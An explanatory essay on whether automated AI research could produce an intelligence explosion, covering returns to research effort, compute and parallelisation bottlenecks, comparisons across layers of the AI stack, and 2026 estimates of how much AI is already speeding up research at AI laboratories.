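These estimates measure how efficiently developers train models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies mainly on the cost of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. It estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

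Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found a much lower r, about 0.32, for the US economy as a whole. They measured efficiency by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. At that r, doubling research effort raises productivity by only 25%. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data and got an r of about 0.25.

That low figure is also uncertain. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity.

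### When AI systems supply the effort

An r of 1 is the threshold for accelerating progress only when AI systems do all the research and the efficiency that improves is their own. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, or E = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the fixed stock of chips. Putting this into the Jones law gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which means r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

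Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Then r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the first four take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If β is 2 instead, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With Stockfish's fitted values, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before.

In the first case, efficiency would keep doubling faster and become infinite in less than 41 months. Nobody expects that to happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that it is also mathematically harder than the equation suggests, because each round of the feedback loop takes time. AI systems have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. If a round always takes at least a month, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement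 is. Progress could still speed up enormously before that limit mattered.

The equation also assumes that AI systems can do every research task. If people still have to do some of them, those tasks delay the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

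None of this applies directly to a SAT solver or a linear programming solver, because a faster solver doesn't do research on better solvers. An r of 3.5 for SAT solvers would mean that research on them has produced large efficiency gains relative to the effort. If AI systems did that research, the amount they did would depend on their own efficiency, not the solver's, so the solver's r wouldn't create a feedback loop.

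Even some AI measures fit the equation poorly. Epoch AI notes that the computer vision figures concern the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures concern the amount of experience a system needs. Neither directly shows how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run.

### Why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates

Research on algorithms also needs computers, which most estimates of r leave out. In many fields algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware. This is odd because a few huge companies with closely coordinated research develop chips, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy what works for others.

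One possible explanation is that better hardware drives software progress. Epoch AI suggests that better machines let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which turn out to be more efficient. Researchers may also know of methods that are better only on large machines. In either case, software progress would slow if the stock of chips stopped growing.

Linear programming fits this explanation, since its algorithms and the machines running them got faster at similar rates until 2001, when progress in both slowed sharply. Mixed-integer programming fits less well, because much of its progress after 1998 came from old ideas that commercial solvers had neglected.

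The choice of fields may also explain part of the coincidence, since most of the textbook algorithms Sherry and Thompson studied improved more slowly than hardware except on very large problems.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

If AI systems supplied a huge amount of labour but the stock of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers could design experiments more carefully and avoid useless ones. But they would still have to test their ideas, and some tests need a lot of computation.

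Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed amount of computation, but if it is below 1, computation eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

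Computation became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared the sizes of these changes in two ways.

| What researchers are assumed to need | Elasticity | Can labour replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation of any kind | 2.58 | Yes |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | No |

In theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the elasticity is 0, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

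The two answers differ because the largest models kept growing. Suppose a company's research computation and its largest training run both grow tenfold. By the first measure, the company has ten times as much computation for experiments. By the second, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before, because each one now takes ten times as much computation.

If the first measure is right, progress on a fixed stock of chips still speeds up whenever r is above 1. If the second is right, progress speeds up only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

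The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research.

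Small experiments are the main way around the problem. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carried over reliably, the same computation would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. But that gain would come only once, so to keep removing the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, as Chan and colleagues note, because they reduce the computation needed for experiments and full-size training in the same proportion.

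### Cutting r by a factor of three

An elasticity of exactly 1 is a compromise between the two answers. Extra labour then always helps, but less than it would if computation grew too. Labour's contribution can be estimated from its share of spending, because in a competitive market an input's share of the budget should match its share of the contribution to research.

AI companies seem to spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computation and one-third on people, although the split is partly a guess. Effective research effort is then proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computation for experiments and L is labour. If labour doubles and computation stays the same, effective effort rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling effective effort would take eight times as much labour.

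For a fixed stock of chips, r must therefore be divided by three. This lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold. The top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

The factor of three depends on the elasticity staying at 1. If the elasticity is higher, companies with plenty of cheap AI labour could reorganise research around that labour, and the penalty would shrink as labour grew. If it is lower, the penalty would get worse. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation that research needs, such as less compute-intensive experiments, approaches that rely less on large runs, and algorithmic improvements that need no experiments.

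The original estimates of r may also be too low, since most of them leave out progress in post-training. But they may be too high, because they come from years when computation was growing quickly. The Stockfish estimate doesn't resolve this, because it measures the returns to extra tests, not what extra programmers would achieve with the same number of tests.

In a July note, METR (2026) considers limits on data, computation and experiments, and finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them. It therefore can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It considers the greatest uncertainty to be how much faster algorithmic progress would be with more capable models.

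### Limits to parallel research

Even with enough computation, a million researchers may not be able to work usefully at the same time, because two teams that write the same paper add little more than one team would. The Jones law accounts for some duplication through λ, but it sets no upper limit on speed. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, a million times as much effort would make progress about 225 times as fast.

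In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. He adds "parallelisation technology" to the model, meaning whatever helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

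There are then three possibilities once AI systems do the research:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

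An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out in this model as long as other inputs stay fixed.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be split up without limit. The first is that some experiments must wait for the results of others. An improvement that requires ten three-day experiments in a row will take at least 30 days, however many chips and researchers are available. The second is coordination, since a million AI researchers need a million useful things to do and a way to learn from each other's results.

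AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. They also won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects this to bring a large jump in how many researchers can work together, but a single jump doesn't remove the limit on that number. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would, until developers learn to make them more varied.

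Research could also speed up without more workers if each AI system became better at choosing what to work on. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and his argument is mainly about when that will happen.

Better software could reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, but developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, and more efficient training would shorten the wait for a model of a given ability. Nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

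Trammell proposes measuring the limits by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and seeing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work, though better coordination software might raise that size. The test would probably reveal more about coordination than about time spent waiting for training runs to finish, because a record NanoGPT run takes less than 90 seconds.

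## Comparing the layers of the AI stack

A kernel takes seconds to test and a new chip takes years, so limits on experiments and parallel work affect some layers of the AI stack far more than others. The table compares the AI layers with the three older kinds of solver. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Field or layer | Yearly gain | Known ceiling | One test | Clarity of score | Effect of scale | Speeds the next round of research? |
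|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.12 | – | – | Exact | Large problems gain more | Hardly |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.22 | – | Up to 24 hours a problem | Exact, but averages depend on the time limit | Hard problems gain more | Hardly |
| SAT solvers | 1.05–1.15 | – | About an hour, $130–190 | Exact | Newer problems gain more | Hardly |
| Architectures and optimisers | 1.24–1.3 in small models | – | 90 seconds, under $1, in a small model | Clear but noisy | Some gains grow | Yes |
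| Data | 1.5 in small models | – | About 7 hours, $24, in a small model | Depends on the choice of tests | Gains from filtering shrink | Yes |
| Post-training | – | – | 10 hours, $34, in a small model | Exact only for checkable tasks | – | Yes |
| Kernels | – | 1.4 times for the best attention kernels | Seconds | Clear but easy to game | Varies with the chip | Yes, slightly |
| Inference | About 3 | For some methods only | – | Clear for cost, less so for quality | – | Yes, at once |
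| Chips | 1.3 per dollar | – | Months | Clear | – | Yes, after years |

The costs are rough estimates that assume a price of $3.44 per chip-hour. The estimate for the data test also assumes a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP on one chip at 40% utilisation. The SAT figure is SATLUTION's computing bill divided by its 70 cycles.

The ceiling column is nearly empty outside kernels and inference. The AI layers differ from the older fields in the last column. A better SAT solver helps engineers check chip designs, while more efficient inference immediately lets the same chips run more automated AI researchers.

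The rates for model design and data are well below the 3 to 6 times a year that *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites for algorithmic efficiency in training. This is partly because the table's figures come from small models and leave out post-training.

### Small models and mixed-integer solvers

At a fixed small scale, better model design makes training 1.24 to 1.3 times as efficient each year. Mixed-integer solvers improved by a factor of 1.22 a year between 2001 and 2020, when the field was already decades old. By this measure, neural network design looks about as mature as mixed-integer programming.

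The much higher rates usually quoted for language models come from years when training runs kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that eleven years of progress produced about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 37% of the larger one. Deep learning may therefore look like a young field largely because growing computation made a few existing ideas more valuable each year.

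However, the solver and model figures aren't strictly comparable. The solver figure compares running times, so it includes gains from better code and some from extra processor cores. The model figures count FLOP, so they exclude gains from faster kernels.

The solver figure also leaves out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish, just as comparisons of neural networks leave out abilities that the old networks lacked.

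"Small" also means something different in each field. One modern chip at 40% utilisation finishes a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, and no developer would sell the resulting model. The solver tests, by contrast, included problems that were hard in 2020. The old problem that took two seconds with either generation of solver, and so showed almost no progress, would be a closer match for the tiny training run.

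Other estimates for small models are higher. Training a GPT-2-style model became about 1.6 times more efficient each year from 2019 to 2026, and the NanoGPT speedrun was still improving by about 90% a year in its later stages. The speedrun is unusual because many people worked on a single target and could speed up the code as well as the model.

Equal yearly rates of improvement wouldn't imply equal returns to research effort either. If effort on model design grew by 90% a year, as the number of authors did in computer vision, a 1.27-fold yearly gain would mean an r of only about 0.4.

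So the match between 1.24 and 1.22 is partly luck. The gap between 20-fold and 3,360-fold is harder to dismiss, though it depends on a long extrapolation. A developer whose computing power stopped growing shouldn't assume that model design would keep improving at the rates of the past decade.

### Where the returns could concentrate

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) makes the case for engineering that takes few resources to test. It argues that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this work. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to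 make it 4 times as fast.

But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is slow. Production code has less room for improvement, and a much faster kernel usually makes a whole model only slightly faster.

Agents also struggle with some of this engineering. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its coding agents succeed without human help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involve writing inference and serving code. The inference tasks may be harder. Still, a program can time inference code within seconds, so a clear score evidently isn't enough to make a task easy to automate.

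Data has a better measured record than model design, at least in small models, and agents can improve it by trial and error.

Genewein and colleagues also describe how data work could continue after developers run out of useful human text. A developer has a model use extra computation on a problem, keeps its best answers, and trains the next model on them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess and Go in roughly this way. It searched ahead from each position, trained its network to predict the results of the search, and searched again with the better network.

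In chess, though, the rules determine who won. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody has an equally fast and reliable score for general intelligence, especially beyond human level, and that self-improvement could stall or go wrong without one.

In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents researched how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

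A new architecture could produce a larger gain than years of such work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers produced a gain of about 350-fold at 2023 scale. One such gain every ten years would average 1.8-fold a year, more than the measured gain from data. In their small-model tests, the switch produced a gain of only 7.9-fold, or 1.23-fold a year over a decade.

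This seems to contradict Anthropic's account of mostly incremental progress, because two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, make up 88% of Gundlach and colleagues' total. The two are easier to reconcile if they describe different periods. The study covers progress only up to 2023, and models have kept improving since then without a comparable change of architecture.

But one case is too few to estimate a rate, and AI agents haven't yet shown that they can find another change of this kind.

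Models show early signs of better research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, a score of 50% doesn't mean a model matches human researchers. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also much easier than inventing an architecture.

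The case for hardware rests on its long record of improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, somewhat faster than the recent rate for AI chips in the table. More computation also allows more full-size experiments, and a shortage of these may be what limits software research. But faster chip design can't remove the months needed to fabricate chips or the time needed to build data centres.

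These answers are more compatible than they seem because they apply over different periods. An agent can improve a kernel today, while a chip it helps design might arrive in two or three years. The disagreement between data and architecture is harder to resolve, because it depends on whether developers can build trustworthy tests for abilities beyond those of human experts, and on whether small experiments can identify ideas that help mainly in large models.

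### How progress in one layer helps another

Part of a layer's value comes from the gains it enables in other layers, which a ranking by each layer's own gains leaves out. In the growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, research is a network of sectors, and progress in one sector can raise productivity in others. A feedback loop can then run through several sectors, even if none could sustain it alone.

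As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and r is 0.6 in each.

1. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software 1.52 times as efficient (2^0.6).
2. With software alone, the same chips can then do 1.52 times as much research. That is less than the doubling of effort that produced the gain, so progress slows down.
3. If chips also become 1.52 times as fast, research capacity rises by 1.52 × 1.52, or 2.3 times.
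4. That is more than a doubling, so progress speeds up.

In this simple case, progress accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. The calculation assumes that both gains arrive together. In practice, software improvements could spread in days while new chips could take years, so any early acceleration would depend on software.

The AVO agent improved kernels for GatedDeltaNet, a newer architecture, far more than kernels for standard attention. A new architecture can therefore create new returns in the kernel layer, even when the returns from optimizing kernels for older designs have nearly run out.

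A new architecture could also make AI researchers less effective until they had enough material to learn about it.

### How far software could still improve

Forecasts of automated research usually combine all the software layers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared the pace of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. It collected efficiency doubling times ranging from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition, and settled on about six months for language models. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

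Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how far such a process might go. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but computation for experiments stays the same and the systems partly duplicate each other's work. In their simple economic model, this makes progress about 15 times as fast. After considering surveys and other methods, they use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

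To assess whether progress would keep accelerating, the analysis starts from Epoch AI's estimate of r for computer vision and adjusts it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to develop new methods for | 1.7 |
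| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6. The range is wide because several of their adjustments are guesses, each large enough to change the conclusion.

The adjustment for larger hardware concerns the same issue as the comparison with mixed-integer solvers. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, or 0.56, which is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for image recognition. The longer doubling time holds performance fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' small-model results would suggest a factor of 0.37 instead. With that factor and the same final adjustment, r is about 0.8, and progress slows down.

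That calculation is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes a leading developer can run only tiny experiments. But it shows how easily the forecast can cross the threshold.

Finally, Davidson and Houlden need the distance to the "effective limits" of software, beyond which it cannot improve. They have no lower bound like the one for sorting, so they use human learning as a reference point. They assume that the first AI system able to automate all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient, or four orders of magnitude, before AI learns as efficiently as people. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

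They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More experience for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best features of different brains | 3 to 10 |
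| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 |

The largest guess comes from applying the Chinchilla rule, about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. By that standard, people have far too little experience for the size of their brains. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

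Multiplying the guesses gives a further gain of about four to fourteen orders of magnitude. The paper reduces the upper figure to ten, partly because some gains may be counted twice. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of six to sixteen orders of magnitude.

The first three items in the list concern data and make up half of the total at the low end and about three-fifths at the high end. If the guesses were right, data would have more room for improvement than learning algorithms. But these are guesses about the brain, and they don't show that any research programme could achieve the gains. The largest improvement Davidson and Houlden found in Epoch AI's records was about a hundredfold, for GPT-2 over three years.

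In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so acceleration ends early. Progress could still be very fast, largely because of the initial speed-up. Their simulations give about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

They say they have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model also can't be used to predict which layer the progress would come from. Earlier AI systems may already have found the easier improvements by the time full automation arrives, which would make the jump smaller.

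### How much AI speeds up research so far

By 2026, the laboratories had their own figures. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

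The agents also cost money to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. On a fixed stock of chips, running the agents would leave less computation for experiments.

Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had about quadrupled their output.

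Such estimates are hard to trust. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. In an earlier METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain from the amount of code instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the value of their work depends equally on code and everything else, then eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. It falls if AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that isn't much needed. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

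A laboratory's progress rises by less than that, because it also depends on computation. Researchers disagree widely about how much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to become about 5 times as fast to double overall progress. It estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of about 8. Anthropic's own statement implies about 40. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives 3.5.

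| Source | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour became 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that progress rises with a fixed power of labour. The same productivity survey result could therefore mean that progress had doubled or had risen by less than a third.

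METR tried to avoid this problem by looking at how fast the models themselves were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It also reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

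The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and asks whether AI could plausibly account for the difference. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

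Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

AI can double the pace of research without replacing the researchers. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model isn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The published results don't show which layers of the stack sped up most. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers.
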